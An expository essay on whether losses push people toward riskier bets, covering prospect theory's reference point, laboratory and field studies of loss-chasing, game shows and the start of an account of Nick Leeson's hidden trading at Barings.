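If the trader who is $10 million down judged her long shot by its average outcome alone, she would take it only if she believed its chance of success was better than one in three, when it is really one in five. She might believe this after a run of losses because she thinks a win is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. She might also have too much faith in her original analysis. If she bought a share at $100 because she thought it was worth $110, and the price has fallen to $60, she now sees a potential gain of $50 instead of $10. Raising her stake is sensible if she is right about the value, but it could lead to much larger losses if other investors have noticed a problem that she missed.

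Sunk costs are another possible cause. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a project and needs another $20 million to finish it. If the finished project will be worth $30 million, the company should finish it, even though it will lose $70 million overall. If the finished project will be worth only $15 million, the company should stop. The $80 million is gone in both cases, so it should not affect the decision. Persisting with a losing project therefore does not prove that the company is making a mistake.

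A manager may still continue the worthless project because stopping would mean admitting she was wrong to start it. In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, business students put more money into a failing division when they had chosen to fund it themselves. This need for self-justification depends on responsibility as well as loss, so a new manager who inherits the project and its losses has less reason to defend it.

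### The gambles that become famous

Some of the apparent link between losing and gambling may come from which cases people notice. Suppose 1,000 traders are each $10 million down, and 100 of them take a gamble with a one-in-five chance of recovering the loss. On average 80 fail, and newspapers report some of those failures. The 20 who recover may never be discovered, and the 900 who close their positions are not newsworthy. A reader who knows only the reported cases will conclude that traders in this position gamble, though nine in ten did not.

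Selection can also mislead a researcher who has complete records. Imagine equal numbers of careful and reckless traders, none of whom changes her behaviour after a loss. They all break even on average, and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of annual results is $2 million for the careful traders and $10 million for the reckless ones. If the results follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reckless traders lose $10 million or more in a year, compared with fewer than one in a million of the careful ones. Nearly everyone with a large loss will therefore take large risks the following year, even though the loss didn't change their behaviour. To detect a real effect, the researcher has to compare each trader with her own earlier behaviour or assign losses at random.

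### Telling the explanations apart

Changing one condition at a time would separate many of these explanations. The table compares four changes for a decision-maker who is behind and faces a gamble that is bad on average. In the first, she personally bears every further loss. In the second, she comes to see her present position as normal, but her options and their consequences stay the same. In the third, she gets more time. In the fourth, no outcome can end her job, her firm or her life, though losses still hurt her.

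Real changes rarely affect only one incentive. For example, a rescue that assures a bank's survival may also cover its losses, which would strengthen the incentive from limited liability. Showing the decision-maker the true odds is a more informative test for mistaken beliefs, as is giving the decision to someone new for self-justification.

| Explanation | She bears the loss | Her reference point moves | The deadline is lifted | Survival is assured |
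|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Gambling stops | No change | Little change | Falls if she keeps a valuable franchise; may rise if others still cover losses |
| Target or tournament | Falls if the size of a failure now matters | No change unless the actual target moves | Falls if a slower route has good odds | Falls if survival was the target |
| Approaching ruin | No change, since she already bears it | No change | No change if decline continues | Gambling stops |
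| Mistaken odds | Little change | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Self-justification | Uncertain | Falls if she accepts the original mistake | May continue for longer | Falls if admitting failure becomes safer |
| Prospect theory | Long shots continue | Gambling falls | Little change | Long shots continue |

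## How the reference point is set and how it moves

In prospect theory, the trader who is $10 million down stops favoring long shots once she sees her present position as normal. To predict her choice, we need to know what level she compares that position with, but neither the 1979 paper nor the 1992 one gave a rule for determining it. Economist Harry Markowitz had the same problem in 1952, when he wrote that a formula for people's "customary wealth" would be convenient but that he didn't have one (quoted in *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020).

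### The candidates

Suppose an investor began the year with $100,000. Her account rose to $130,000 in June and now stands at $110,000. Her goal was $120,000, she had recently come to expect $115,000, and her colleagues, who started with the same amount, have about $105,000 each. Whether she is behind depends on which of the other figures she takes as her reference point.

| Reference point | An agent is behind when | The investor with $110,000 |
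|---|---|---|
| Status quo | An outcome leaves it worse off than it is now | Neither ahead nor behind |
| Purchase price or starting wealth | It has less than it began with | $10,000 ahead |
| Goal | It has not reached the goal | $10,000 behind |
| Recent expectations | It has less than it recently expected | $5,000 behind |
| Best past level | It is below its own record | $20,000 behind |
| Other people's results | It has less than they do | $5,000 ahead |
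| Safest available outcome | It ends up with less than it could have made sure of | Neither, if she can sell at once |

A person may use several reference points at the same time. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that people may judge a salary partly against their past pay, partly against what they expected and partly against what their peers earn.

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued in 1999 that a goal can serve as a reference point even when nothing else depends on reaching it. If two salespeople each make 35 sales for the same pay, the one who aimed for 40 is behind and the one who aimed for 30 is ahead. The roulette player's $100 target was different, because the player had no use for a smaller amount. Firms' aspiration levels, and the targets that language models set for themselves in some gambling experiments, may be of either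 kind.

Köszegi and Rabin (2004) argue in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that expectations set the reference point. They argue that experiments that seem to show a status quo reference point fit this view equally well, because people in those experiments probably expected to keep what they had.

An agent that measures itself against its best past level is behind almost all the time. After 100 fair coin tosses for $1 each, a player has a 46% chance of having less than she started with, but a 92% chance of having less than she did at her peak. Suppose an agent instead measures itself against the safest available outcome. If it can stop, that outcome is its present position, so it is not behind when it makes its next choice, however much it has already lost.

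### One loss, three reference points

In the earlier example, the agent with the median parameters is 100 down and can toss a fair coin, winning 100 on heads and losing another 100 on tails. The table gives the value of each choice when the reference point has not moved, has moved halfway down and has moved all the way down.

| Reference point | Stopping | Heads | Tails | Value of stopping | Value of tossing |
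|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | −100 | 0 | −200 | −129.5 | −108.2 |
| Halfway down | −50 | +50 | −150 | −70.4 | −70.8 |
| Present position | 0 | +100 | −100 | 0 | −34.6 |

The middle row, for example, comes from

0.421 × 50^0.88 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 150^0.88 = 13.2 − 84.0 = −70.8

where 0.421 and 0.454 are the decision weights for an even chance of a gain and of a loss.

The agent accepts the toss in the first row, is almost indifferent in the second and refuses in the third. As the reference point falls, heads becomes a gain, so loss aversion no longer cancels out, and the agent gives that gain less weight than the further loss it risks. The agent starts refusing when the reference point has moved 49 of the 100. The trader's odds are worse, so she refuses her one-in-five long shot after less adaptation, once her reference point has fallen by about $2.3 million of the $10 million.

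Adaptation also reduces the largest catastrophic loss the agent will risk. In the gamble with a 99% chance of recovery, full adaptation lowers it from about 3,900 to about 1,500.

A goal can put an agent behind its reference point before it has lost anything. Suppose an agent starts at zero and takes a goal of 100 as its reference point, so it is already 100 behind. A coin toss to win or lose 100 will either bring it to the goal or leave it 200 short. The agent accepts the toss, which it would refuse without the goal. A distant goal has less effect on small bets. If the goal is 1,000 away, the same toss is only about 1% better than doing nothing.

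### Which reference points people use

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu asked 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices, each between two options with known odds. Each participant had a one-in-three chance of playing one of the choices for real. On average, those who did earned more than half the average weekly salary.

The researchers compared six rules for setting the reference point, using the same equations for curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting under each. They estimated that 30% of participants used the status quo as their reference point and another 30% used the safest available outcome, which is the better of the two options' worst results. If one option pays 100 or 0 and the other pays 75 or 25, the reference point under this second rule is 25.

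A further 20% compared each result of a gamble with the other results it could have produced, which is one version of the expectations theory. That share fell to 10% when the researchers removed probability weighting from the expectations rules. The other three rules set the reference point at the lower of the two options' best results (10%), a gamble's average result (6%) or its most likely result (1%). Together the six rules predicted about 70% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation, which is about as well as any rule could do, since participants who faced the same choice twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

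People who have just lost 100 would refuse the coin toss if they used either of the two most common rules and took the status quo to be their present position. But the participants in Moldova had not just lost anything, and all their possible payoffs were positive. Baillon and colleagues did not test goals or earlier outcomes as reference points. The safest-outcome rule also fits badly with the 1979 experiment, where nearly everyone gambled to avoid a certain loss of 3,000. Under that rule, the certain loss becomes the reference point, and an agent with the median parameters would accept that loss rather than gamble. People may use the rule for gains but not for losses, or they may treat hypothetical losses differently.

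### How far it moves after a loss

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a stock at $30 and were delighted to find it at $36 a month later. The students then gave the price that would make them just as happy again the next month. A student whose reference point had stayed at $30 would answer $36, and one whose reference point had moved to $36 would answer $42. The average answer was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had moved by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. Other students imagined a fall to $24 and gave the price that would make them equally sad again. Their average answer of $21.49 implies a move of $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

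Under the 1992 equations, someone whose reference point has moved 42% of the way still just barely accepts the coin toss. When the question had the students sell the stock at $24 and buy it back at the same price, the move rose to $3.07, or 51% of the way, slightly past the point where the equations predict that the person starts refusing the toss. This is one reason to expect paper losses and realized losses to have different effects.

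Arkes and colleagues suggest that people adapt more slowly to losses because doing so hurts less. A second loss hurts less when it is added to the first, on the flatter part of the curve, than when the person has accepted the first as final and counts the second as a fresh loss. Because people adapt faster to gains, a person can be behind without having lost any money. If the stock rises to $36 and then quickly falls back to $30, the average student has broken even but is about $4 below her new reference point.

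An experiment with real money suggested much fuller adaptation. The 100 students who took part held stocks bought at $20 that had moved to $26 or $14 and would next rise or fall by $4 on a coin toss. They named the lowest price at which they would sell before the toss, and the researchers used the value function to infer the reference point implied by each price. In the basic version, the reference point had moved by $5.75 after the $6 gain and by $5.13 after the $6 loss. The latter is 86% of the loss, and a person who has adapted that much should refuse a fair toss to recover it.

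Both methods show that people adapt more to gains, but their results differ on whether a typical loser will gamble. *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2008) found the same asymmetry in China, South Korea and the United States. In the questionnaire, the American students' reference points moved by $2.56 after a $6 loss and the Asian students' by $4.21. In the trading experiment, selling and rebuying the stock slightly increased adaptation among the Americans but reduced it among the Asian students.

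The amounts in the trading experiments are less reliable than the asymmetry. In the cross-cultural study, the researchers used other questions to estimate the exponent of the value function at 0.84 for Americans and 0.97 for Asians. With those exponents, they could find a reference point that explained the selling price in only 20–30% of cases. The poor fit may be partly because their calculations left out probability weighting. They used an exponent of 0.5 instead, and had used 0.2 in the earlier study. The asymmetry appeared with every combination of parameters they tried.

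Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, asked people directly for their reference points. They told 55 students in Mannheim to imagine that they had bought a stock just before going on holiday and had been unable to trade since. For each of 63 price histories, the students named the selling price that would make them neither happy nor unhappy. The researchers designed pairs of histories that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the current price, peak, low and average were the same, but the purchase price was €250 in one history and €150 in the other. The average reference point was €235 when the stock had cost €250 and €182 when it had cost €150.

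Across all the price histories, the purchase price had a weight of about 50% in the reference point, the current price 30% and the prices in between 20%. The peak had little influence once the researchers accounted for the average price. By contrast, Uri Gneezy found in an earlier trading experiment that people were most willing to sell at a past peak, although he did not formally test the peak against other possible reference points. *Formation and adaptation of reference prices in grain marketing* found in an experiment that grain farmers use the highest price to date as well as the current price and their expectations.

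By the formula that Baucells and colleagues fitted, a stock's fall from €100 to €90 moves the reference point to €96.23, or 38% of the way. This is close to the 42% in the first American questionnaire. In the longer histories, of six to ten prices, the purchase price had a weight of 47%, so a stock that fell at once and stayed down would move the reference point only about halfway to the new price. The same three researchers confirmed in *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011) that the weights of intermediate prices don't decline steadily as the prices get older, so yesterday's reference point and today's price are not enough to calculate today's reference point.

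These averages lie near the 49% switch, where small differences between people change the prediction. If they had the median parameters and had just lost, the 16 Mannheim students who relied mainly on the purchase price would accept the coin toss, the eight who relied mainly on the current price would refuse it, and many of the 30 who relied on a mixture would be close to indifferent.

### Can a free reference point explain anything?

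In the three-position example, an economist can say that the reference point had not moved if the agent accepts, and that it had moved if the agent refuses. If the choice is the only evidence about the reference point, neither choice could count against the theory. Baillon and colleagues make this objection, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger call the reference point a "major degree of freedom" that researchers have taken advantage of.

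Köszegi and Rabin reply by fixing the reference point in advance. They assume that people have rational expectations, including correct expectations about their own behaviour. A plan counts as a "personal equilibrium" only if a person who expects to follow it would then want to carry it out. If several plans qualify, a later refinement of the theory selects the one that gives the person the highest overall utility. The options and the odds then determine the reference point, so the economist has much less room to adjust it afterwards.

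In a simple version of the theory, the value curve has no bend, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and the feeling of gaining a sum matters as much as the money itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that has lost 100 and has had time to absorb the loss will risk a further 100 on a coin toss only for a prize of more than 162.50, if it expects to stop. If it expects to toss, it will accept any toss that is even slightly in its favour, because stopping would also feel like a loss when it was hoping for a win. It does not accept a bet that loses money on average in either case. Desperate gambling would have to come from losses that the agent did not expect, and it should fade as expectations catch up.

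The evidence for this stricter theory is mixed. Charles Sprenger (2015) offered people a choice between a certain $10 and an even chance of $30 or nothing. In a series of choices, 54% preferred the $10 when it was the fixed option, but only 32% did when the gamble was the fixed option. This fits the idea that people who have come to expect a gamble are more willing to take it. It also shows how easily an experimenter can move a reference point by accident. O'Donoghue and Sprenger conclude that the predicted effect of expectations does not appear reliably in experiments on trading goods and on effort.

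Defenders of the theory can reply that participants were surprised and had no time to form new expectations, but this restores some of the freedom to choose the reference point that the theory was meant to remove. Köszegi and Rabin admit that deciding which expectations count as "recent" takes judgment. That judgment largely determines what the theory predicts for someone who has just lost.

The objection is much weaker if researchers measure the reference point separately from the choice they want to explain. The selling prices in the trading experiments don't provide a separate measure, because the researchers used prospect theory to infer reference points from them. A researcher could instead use the Mannheim question, asking people who have just lost what price would leave them neither happy nor unhappy before offering them the coin toss. If those who named the old price were no more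 likely to accept than those who named the new one, the result would cast serious doubt on prospect theory's explanation.

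## Experiments and field data on people who have just lost

The classic evidence that people gamble to avoid losses has held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Nearly all the original results replicated, though 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

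The reflection effect was the least reliable of the six patterns tested. It appeared in 73% of the comparisons, while the other five patterns appeared in every country. It held in every country when people chose between a sum that was certain or 90% likely and a larger, less likely one. But it appeared in only three countries when they chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who is behind can stop and accept a certain loss, so the more reliable result is the relevant one here.

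Even so, people facing losses often have only a mild appetite for risk. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, offered 254 Americans a certain loss of $100 or a coin toss between losing $200 and losing nothing, and 56% chose the toss. When the same amounts were gains, 16% of another group chose the toss. People were therefore much less cautious about losses than about gains, but they still split almost evenly. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* also found that people facing losses were roughly neutral towards risk. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, people who learned the odds by trying the options gambled less over losses than over gains even when the outcomes were equally likely, so the effect of learning from experience isn't confined to rare events.

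All these people were choosing among losses that had not happened yet, whereas the trader has already lost $10 million. Someone who chooses between a certain loss of $100 and a coin toss that loses $200 or nothing faces the same final outcomes as someone who has just lost $100 and can toss a coin to win or lose another $100. But refusing the toss means accepting a new loss only in the first case. The two choices feel alike only to someone whose reference point has stayed where it was before the loss.

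### Breaking even and playing with house money

In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked business students whether they would gamble after winning or losing $30. Li and Feldman put the same questions to 504 Americans online, who had to imagine the earlier win or loss.

| Earlier result | Choice | Original students who gambled | 2025 respondents who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Toss a coin to win or lose $9, or stop | 70% | 28% |
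| Lost $30 | Toss a coin to win or lose $9, or stop | 40% | 17% |
| Lost $30 | Take a one-in-three chance of $30, or a certain $10 | 60% | 24% |

Thaler and Johnson used the term "house-money effect" for the students' boldness after a win, because people seemed to treat their winnings as the casino's money. After a loss, most students turned cautious except when the gamble could bring them back to zero, an exception known as the break-even effect.

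After the $30 loss, most of the students refused the coin toss but accepted the chance to break even. The 1992 equations don't produce this pattern with either an unchanged reference point or a fully adjusted one. They imply that an agent that still measures outcomes from before the loss accepts both gambles, though it only just accepts the toss, while an agent that has fully adjusted to the loss refuses both.

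Thaler and Johnson proposed that people feel a second loss separately from the first, and perhaps more sharply, rather than adding the two together as loss-domain convexity requires. The retest supports them on this point. Of 253 respondents, 86% said that losing $9 would hurt more after a loss of $30 than on its own, and 79% said the same about losing $9 after a loss of $1,000. If people's feelings followed the value function and their reference point had not moved, losing the $9 would hurt less in both cases.

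The evidence for the break-even effect was much weaker. Only 24% of respondents took the gamble that could erase the loss, compared with 17% who took the coin toss. Li and Feldman suspect that even this difference had little to do with breaking even, because the coin toss could deepen the loss and the other gamble could not. Their study also had no comparison group that had neither won nor lost. Their respondents were generally much more cautious than the business students, perhaps because they were older, had nothing at stake or were answering during the pandemic.

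The evidence that people take more risks with house money is also weaker than its fame suggests. Dan (2025), in *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, combined 36 studies and found a small to moderate effect, which shrank in more realistic settings and in more recent work. Many of those studies gave people a windfall rather than a gambling win. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separated the two and found that windfalls consistently led people to take more risks, while earlier gambling wins did so far less often.

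### Paper losses and realized losses

Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that studies of losses had conflicting results because some left the loss on paper and others made people settle it. In his main experiment, participants received $8 in an envelope and could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. A bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third round, one group had to take any losses out of the envelope and hand the cash to the experimenter. The other group only learned their balance. Among the 53 people who had lost all three rounds, those with paper losses raised their stakes by an average of 23 cents in the final round, while those who had handed over the cash cut theirs by an average of 15 cents.

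Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment in Mannheim with 203 people and stakes in euros. Among the 115 who lost all three rounds, those who paid up cut their stakes by 12 cents, much as in the original experiment, but those with paper losses raised theirs by only 4 cents. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from a cut of 9 cents to a rise of 17, so it includes no change and excludes the original rise of 23 cents. The difference between the groups was 16 cents, less than half the original, and was statistically significant only when Merkle and colleagues pooled the two experiments (p = 0.12 for the new one alone). The caution after a settled loss therefore replicated reasonably well, but the chasing of paper losses did not.

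Merkle and colleagues also analysed the people who were ahead, including those in Imas's data, and ran two more experiments with different lotteries. The table gives the average change in stake between the third and fourth rounds, in dollars for Imas's data and in euros for the other experiments.

| Lottery | Position after three rounds | Balance left on paper | Balance settled |
|---|---|---|---|
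| One-in-six chance of 7 times the stake (Imas) | Behind | +0.23 | −0.15 |
| | Ahead | +0.47 | −0.08 |
| One-in-six chance of 7 times the stake (Merkle and colleagues) | Behind | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| | Ahead | +0.13 | −0.09 |
| Even chance of 2.33 times the stake | Behind | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| | Ahead | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Five-in-six chance of 1.4 times the stake | Behind | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| | Ahead | 0.00 | 0.00 |

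In both experiments with the long shot, people with paper gains raised their stakes by more than people with paper losses. The groups were small (only nine people in Imas's data had a paper gain), so the difference could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that being behind makes people bolder than being ahead. An open account seems to encourage betting whether people are ahead or behind, and loss-domain convexity cannot explain this when they are ahead. Merkle and colleagues suggest that a paper gain acts as a cushion, because a new loss only reduces the winnings. Of 12 people who were ahead by €2 or less, 11 bet no more than they had won.

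The design also gave losers little reason to raise their stakes. The Mannheim participants with paper losses had lost an average of €2.67. At odds of six to one, a winning bet of 45 cents would recover that, and they were already betting 78 cents. By the last round they were betting less than in the first.

With the other two lotteries, settling the account made no significant difference, and participants did not chase losses on average. The even-chance lottery showed a hint of the break-even effect. Participants with paper losses who could still get back to zero raised their stakes by 11 cents, while those who had lost too much to do so cut theirs by 38 cents. The two groups totaled only 22 people, and the difference was not significant.

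The lottery with a five-in-six chance of winning is the closest of the three to a gamble that usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. People who were behind were no more willing to take it. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, found something similar in a large experiment where people tended to choose gambles of this shape. They took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and it mattered little whether the result was realized or only on paper. But the rare bad outcome in Mannheim cost at most €2. Merkle and colleagues had wanted to test the reverse of the long shot, a small chance of losing several times the stake, but laboratory rules did not let participants lose more than they had received.

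All these Mannheim lotteries also favoured the player, returning an average of about €1.17 for every euro staked. Raising a stake after a loss therefore increased the player's expected winnings, so even Imas's original result does not show people accepting bad odds to recover their losses.

### Gamblers who chase

Some gamblers chase their losses even though the odds in commercial gambling are bad. Clinicians treat chasing as a symptom of gambling disorder. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) cites a survey in which 76% of people with the disorder said they chased losses, as did 51% of those at risk of it. It also describes a study of 226 online sports bettors who closed their accounts because of gambling problems. In the three weeks before closing, they raised their stakes and lost more. The timing exaggerates the pattern, though, since people are likely to close an account just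 after their worst run.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether settling a loss would help. They recruited 732 people who had gambled in the past year and gave each an imaginary $10 to bet on a lottery. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake, for an expected loss of 17%. The experimenters fixed the sequence of wins and losses so that nearly everyone was behind after six bets. About half the participants then cashed out of one simulated gambling website and deposited the remaining money in another, while the rest saw their balance and carried on. The experimenters excluded 11 people who were not behind after six bets and 32 who failed other checks, leaving 689.

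Cashing out led people without gambling problems to bet a significantly smaller share of their balance. It had no significant effect on the people most likely to chase their losses, those who had gambling problems or were at risk of them. Participants cashed out with a few clicks and played with imaginary money, so the results may differ when cashing out takes more effort or the money is real.

Chasing can also mean continuing to play after a loss instead of quitting. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) gave 990 British slot players a £5 bonus that they could keep or gamble at 30 pence a spin. Players were more likely to continue after a loss than after a win, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But a quarter of the participants never played, the average was 18 spins, and only ten people continued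 until the money ran out. To protect people with high scores for gambling problems, the experiment excluded them, which probably removed many of the heaviest chasers.

Laboratory games may also be too short to show much chasing. Zhang and colleagues report that, with fair lotteries, chasing emerged only when people faced at least 27 rounds, while Alex Imas's experiment had four. Rawley Heimer, Zwetelina Iliewa, Imas and Martin Weber used experiments and a brokerage's records to compare people's plans with their later behaviour. People typically planned to stop if they lost and continue if they won, but once they had started, they tended to quit while ahead and continue while behind.

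Prospect theory can explain the change of mind. A plan to quit early when losing and carry on when winning turns a long series of coin tosses into something like a lottery ticket, with many small losses and a rare large win. Probability weighting makes that plan attractive at the start. Once the person is behind, the next decision is about a single toss, and convexity favours taking it. The same conflict between planning and acting appeared in the doubling calculations, where the agent refused a plan of three tosses but accepted each toss as it came. An order that closes the position automatically therefore protects against chasing better than an intention to stop does.

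### Casinos, racetracks and trading floors

Field data cover longer periods and people's own money, but nobody assigns the losses at random. In *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021) used the slot-machine records of individual customers at a Swiss casino. They treated losses during a visit as paper losses, which were realized when the customer went home. Customers tended to take more risk after losing within a visit, but less on their next visit if they had gone home with a loss.

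That fits Imas's theory well, but the size of the losses complicates it. In *How Do Humans Respond to Huge Financial Losses?*, Mujcic and Powdthavee (2022) report that the caution on later visits followed losses of more than 800 Swiss francs, whereas the average loss was about 30. A customer who has lost 800 francs may bet less only because she has less money. The records also don't include any later bets by people who never came back.

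Losing seems to make racetrack bettors more careful, even before they go home. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, followed individual bettors and found that they made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. The bettors wanted to break even, but often tried to do so with less risky bets. Wanting to recover a loss therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to bet on long shots. However, the losses averaged only about $10, which a bettor can try to recover by backing a favourite, an option that a trader who is $10 million down does not have.

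Studies of professional traders have produced contradictory results. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway reported in 2005 that futures traders in Chicago took more risk in the afternoon after a losing morning than after a winning one. In 2008, Alex Frino and colleagues reported the opposite for a similar market. Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues (2010) also found that market makers in Taiwan took more risk after profitable mornings.

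Differences in temperament could explain the disagreement, but so could differences in the consequences of a morning's result. A loss can use up a trader's risk limit or lead a supervisor to intervene. A profit may convince her that she has understood the day's market, in which case she bets more because she expects to win. Traders who have to close their positions by evening also face a deadline, and those whose pay depends on profitable days have a threshold to reach. These incentives vary between exchanges, and a comparison of mornings with afternoons cannot separate them from a preference for risk after losses.

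*Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* analysed 28.5 million trades by about 81,000 people and reported clear evidence of the reflection effect. But investors who keep a losing position open may simply expect the price to recover. Steffen Meyer and Michaela Pagel (2022), as summarized by Zhang and colleagues, provide better evidence by studying private investors who had to realize losses because of events outside their control. These investors were less likely to put the money back into the market than investors with paper losses or realized gains. They did not choose when to sell, so their beliefs about the price cannot explain why they sold, though the forced sale may still have changed their view of investing.

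### Very large losses

No ethics board would let an experimenter take £90,000 from a participant, but contestants on the British game show *The £100k Drop* can lose that much. Each pair of contestants receives £100,000 in cash and faces seven questions. For each question, the pair spreads its remaining money across the possible answers and loses whatever it placed on the wrong ones. It cannot win back what it loses, and it takes home what is left after the last question. Mujcic and Powdthavee recorded the choices of 177 pairs, of whom 29 left with any money.

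Pairs that had just lost money spread their remaining money more widely. Losing £10,000 made a pair about 6 percentage points more likely to spread it as evenly as the rules allowed, and losing at least half of what they had left made them about 13 points more likely to do so. The estimates compare each pair with its own behaviour in other rounds and account for the questions getting harder.

Beliefs could still explain the result, because a wrong answer can shake a pair's confidence in its general knowledge. Selection is also a problem, because a pair that puts everything on one wrong answer is out of the game, so every pair that loses money and stays in must have spread its bets in the previous round. Mujcic and Powdthavee control for that earlier choice, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The sums were huge, but the contestants had owned the money for only a few minutes.

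*Deal or No Deal* produced a different result with similarly large sums. A contestant holds a closed briefcase containing an unknown prize and opens other briefcases to rule out the prizes inside them. Between rounds, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's briefcase for a guaranteed sum. Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) studied the Dutch, German and American versions and found that contestants became more willing to gamble after they opened briefcases with the largest prizes and so lost the chance to win them. Contestants who had been unusually lucky also became more willing to gamble, as did the people with paper gains in Mannheim.

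One Dutch contestant, Frank, began with a chance of winning €5 million. After a series of unlucky choices, only two prizes remained, €10 and €10,000. The banker offered him €6,000, about €1,000 more than the average of the two. Frank refused and won €10. He had made a bad bet with real and substantial money just after his prospects collapsed. A reference point that lags behind events explains his refusal, but the break-even effect does not, because €10,000 could not restore what he had hoped to win. For the same reason, his choice was not quite a gamble for resurrection.

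Besides whether a contestant can recover, the two shows differ in what contestants lose and what they choose between afterwards. A *Deal or No Deal* contestant loses expected winnings and then decides whether to accept a certain sum, which may seem like a painful admission of defeat. Contestants on *The £100k Drop* watch cash disappear through a trapdoor and have no certain sum to accept. They choose between concentrating their bet and spreading it more widely, and only spreading it protects them against leaving with nothing in the next round.

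After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Lionel Page, David Savage and Benno Torgler (2014) visited homeowners on both sides of the edge of the flooded area and offered each a choice between $10 and a scratch card with a small chance of winning $500,000. Those whose homes had flooded were 50% more likely to take the card. Because a small difference in height could determine whose house flooded, the two groups should have been similar beforehand, which makes the study unusually good evidence that a large loss can make people more willing to gamble on a small chance of a large win.

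It is weaker evidence about desperate risks, however, because the homeowners gave up only $10. For someone facing an enormous repair bill, $10 is useless while $500,000 would solve the problem. Like the roulette player who needs $100 tonight, such a person can prefer the gamble without any special feeling about losses. Natural disasters do not always increase risk-taking, either. Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah found that villagers in Indonesia who had recently suffered a flood or an earthquake chose safer gambles than their neighbours.

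### When losses make people bolder

People are most likely to take more risk after a loss when they have not yet settled it, the next bet could plausibly erase it, and they decide one bet at a time. Gambling problems make chasing losses more likely and harder to stop. People more often become cautious once they have paid or can no longer win the money back. Both patterns have too many exceptions to be rules. For example, the Mannheim participants with paper losses barely changed their stakes, and Frank gambled when he could no longer recover.

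The reference point explains part of this pattern. Handing over cash probably helps people accept a loss, which moves their reference point, and prospect theory predicts the caution that follows. But the theory does not predict that people with unrealized gains will also become bolder, or that a second loss will hurt more than the first. The fact that people bet more while they are losing does not show that losing is the cause, since winners also bet more in several of these studies.

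The most relevant features of the trader's situation are that her loss is still on paper and that one trade could reverse it. Both make the long shot more tempting. There is almost no evidence on whether she would also accept a small chance of ruining the bank. The experiments with rare large losses found no increase in risk-taking among people who were behind, but participants in Mannheim could lose only a few euros.

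## Rogue traders and failing banks

Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a London merchant bank over 230 years old. By the end of February 1995 he had lost more than twice the bank's capital on bets that he made in Singapore and hid from his employers. Official inquiries in London and Singapore reconstructed his trades, so his case shows better than most how a losing trader's bets can grow.

### Leeson's hidden account

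Leeson traded futures on the Singapore exchange. Someone who buys a futures contract on a share index gains if the index rises and loses if it falls. The exchange demands cash, called margin, to cover losses as they arise. Officially, Leeson was exploiting small price differences between Singapore and Japan by buying contracts in one place and selling matching ones in the other, which carries little risk. But he also ran the back office, which recorded and settled his own trades.

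On 3 July 1992, two days after his unit began trading on the exchange, Leeson opened account 88888. The firm's system listed it as an error account, which traders use to correct minor mistakes. Brown and Steenbeek report in *Doubling* that the Singapore inspectors concluded from the number of trades in its first month that it could never have been only an error account. Around 8 July, before he had any large losses, Leeson arranged for reports to London to leave the account out, which gave him a way to hide trades.

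*Not Just One Man*, an account of the collapse, reproduces the London inquiry's comparison of what Leeson reported with what he actually earned.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

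Leeson created part of this gap by falsifying the recorded prices of trades between accounts. In one week of January 1995, he credited about ¥2.2 billion of false profit to an official account and recorded a matching loss in the hidden one.

Brown and Steenbeek report that until October 1993, Leeson always recovered his losses. In his memoir, he describes recovering them that year by raising his stakes, "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". In July a rising market turned a £6 million loss into a profit, but he was using the hidden account again the following Monday.

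From January 1994 he also sold large numbers of options on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares. He sold them in pairs, one exposing him to a large rise in the index and the other to a large fall. He kept most of what the buyers had paid if the index stayed near a set level, but he could lose many times as much if it moved far in either direction. This resembles the crash insurance that the trader in the first section could sell. The median agent in the 1992 equations refuses such gambles, but Leeson also needed the cash from the options to pay margin on his other bets, so his choice is weak evidence of how he weighed a small chance of ruin.

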